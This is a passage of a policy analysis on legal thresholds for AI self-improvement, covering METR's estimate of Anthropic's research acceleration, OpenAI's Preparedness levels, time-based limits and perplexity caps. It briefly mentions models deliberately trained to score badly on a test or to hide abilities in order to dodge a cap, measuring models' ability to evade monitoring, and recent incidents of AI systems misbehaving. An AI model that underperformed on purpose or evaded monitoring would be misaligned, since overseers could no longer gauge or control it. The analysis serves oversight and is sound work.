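These effects explain how Claude can write most of Anthropic's code without making the company's research several times faster. A statute based on the share of code that AI writes would have covered Anthropic well before its pace of progress doubled, and it would also cover a small start-up that lets an agent write its website.

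### Anthropic's threshold

The companies' own safety policies use the pace of progress instead. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling includes better algorithms as well as extra computing power. The threshold applied if Anthropic observed or projected two years of progress, at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, within a single year. Anthropic put that average at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was a gain of roughly a thousandfold in one year.

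A doubling was still the benchmark in August 2026, when Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

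If a statute set the limit at 2, a company at 1.97 would comply by a margin of 1.5 per cent, far smaller than the error in any such estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic had relied on weaker evidence in its February report, including a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) concluded that the survey revealed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted missing answers as a no. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it can do all of it. A law that takes effect only at full automation would have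 the same gap.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. A threshold that includes expectations can take effect before the acceleration happens, which suits a duty to add safeguards. It would work poorly for a criminal ban, because the main evidence against the company would be its own forecast, which it would have a strong incentive to keep low.

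### What METR measured

Five days before that filing, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for the work for free.

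The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Way of estimating | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
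| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A legal threshold of 2 falls inside three of these four ranges or estimates, so a prosecutor could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Anthropic had passed it. But a regulator that needed only good grounds for concern could act on the same figures.

A regulator could not easily reproduce the figures, either. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are internal, and the reference page *Epoch AI* explains that the index's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A statute would need to give inspectors the right to see such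 evidence and a duty to keep it secret.

The wording of the threshold also matters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase and would have raised the pace only to 1.8 by itself. Anthropic would then meet a threshold worded as "progress has doubled" but not one worded as "AI has doubled progress".

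The law also needs to specify the period of comparison. Suppose that a model's score rises by 10 points in one year and by 20 points in each of the next two. The pace in both later years is double that of the first year. But if each year is compared with the one before, the pace doubles in the second year and is unchanged in the third. A law that used this year-by-year comparison would stop applying to a laboratory that kept up its faster pace.

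Pace tests are also slow to give a result. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year, and individual models score up to 4 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubles, the extra gain after three months is only 3.5 points, which could be chance. After a year it is 14 points, which is too much to be chance, but by then the laboratory has made two years' progress at the old rate. METR published its estimate about thirteen months after the start of the faster period it measured. It also thought that other causes had probably contributed more than AI in late 2025, so the date when AI became the main cause is even less certain.

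### OpenAI's "High" threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level of AI self-improvement if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to the researchers' position in 2024. The fixed starting year keeps the comparison from shifting over time.

This comparison is hard to make in practice. An assistant would contribute about one day of work for each day a researcher works. OpenAI reports that its agents produce more than three days of research output in that time, which at face value is well above that threshold. But as with the ten charts, some of that output may be work that nobody would have asked an assistant to do. An inspector would need to find out what the researchers finished that they would not have finished without the agents.

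A model can reach the framework's next level, "Critical", by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. An inspector could check this from release dates and test scores, but only after the self-improvement loop had been running for months. The framework therefore also counts a model as "Critical" if it is a research agent better than human scientists, which evaluators could in principle detect sooner.

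### A limit on speed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. He proposed a time-based limit concerning a period after a company finishes training a new model, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

A limit based on time is attractive to drafters because an inspector would need only two dates, the end of training and the model's first use in research, and would not have to measure anyone's share of the work. Suppose a laboratory takes four months to build each successor model, and a law keeps every new model out of AI research for its first two months. The laboratory would complete two cycles a year instead of three. If each cycle improved its models by half, a year's gain would fall from 3.4-fold to 2.25-fold.

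Companies could still dispute the first date, because developers often continue to train a model after they start using it. The wait would also build up unused AI ability, a problem that *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes for delayed deployment in general. If the law lapsed or a company broke it, progress could jump.

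### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would have to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. They argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and said that pausing work on its strongest models in September had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage.

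Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mainly from getting better at predicting text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the pieces that actually came next. Suppose that a text begins "She poured the" and continues "tea into a cup":

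| Next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| into | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| cup | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| All four multiplied together | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

For N words, perplexity is the N-th root of 1 divided by the product of the probabilities the model gave those words. Model A's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, so it was as unsure on average as someone choosing between four equally likely words. Model B's perplexity is 2, so it was as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for model A and 0.69 for model B.

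*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's test text was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken a laboratory almost three years at the old rate and would take less than five months at the new one. A legislature that set a cap on log-perplexity in the slow period could easily have misjudged how soon it would apply.

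Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement because it falls when methods improve as well as when training runs grow. A developer can also track it during training and stop at the limit. A perplexity limit would cover a successor model whether people or agents did the research, so nobody would have to decide whether the development was automated.

### Kaplan's reply

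Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

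Loss leaves out much of a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a cap based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

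In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights to estimate what a cap might achieve. At a fixed perplexity, their scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. If the same held for leading laboratories, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less if laboratories moved staff and chips into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects this shift and considers it dangerous because flawed training tasks have contributed to recent incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

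Kaplan's other objection is that a laboratory could make the number worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, even though it could be very capable.

A subtler trick might escape notice. Suppose one word makes up a hundredth of the test text, and a model normally gives it a probability of 0.1 where it occurs. If the company trained the model to lower that probability to one in a million, the log-perplexity would rise by about 0.115. That is more than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a little further training could probably restore the word's normal probability.

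Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and try to draw out any abilities a company has hidden. They concede that some changes, such as a new way of splitting text into pieces, could raise perplexity even if a company is hiding nothing. They still favour the cap as part of a wider limit, but warn that reinforcement learning on today's pretrained models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter AI despite the cap.

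A regulator would also need a common test. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units (OpenAI used its own private code), so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared test fairly easily. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a laboratory that trained on it would get a falsely low score, and one that wanted to avoid the limit could train its model to do badly on it.

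Besides perplexity, Kaplan would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Only the last directly concerns the self-improvement loop, and measuring it raises the same problem METR faced, of estimating a company's pace from evidence that the company controls.

### The test programs under measured thresholds

These tests exclude small projects without listing them as exceptions, because a student's tuner has no visible effect on the pace of a whole company. In the second column, "covered" means that NIST's director could request information about a program's use.

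| Program | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | AI-driven progress has doubled | Perplexity cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating program | Not covered | Not caught | Not caught |
| Self-compiling compiler | Not covered | Not caught | Not caught |
| Hyperparameter tuner | Covered only if it counts as AI and helped to build a frontier model under test | Not caught | Not caught, though the cap applies to any model it tunes |
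| AutoML system | Covered only if it helped to build such a model | Not caught | Not caught, though the cap applies to any model it designs |
| AutoGPT | Covered only if it helped to build such a model | Not caught | Not caught |
| BabyAGI (2023) | Covered only if it helped to build such a model | Not caught | Not caught |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Covered only if it helped to build such a model | Not caught | Not caught, because the model's weights stay frozen |
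| Laboratory research loop | Covered if the company signs an agreement | Caught, but only after the pace has changed, unless forecasts count | Caught when pretraining reaches the cap, but not for gains from reinforcement learning |
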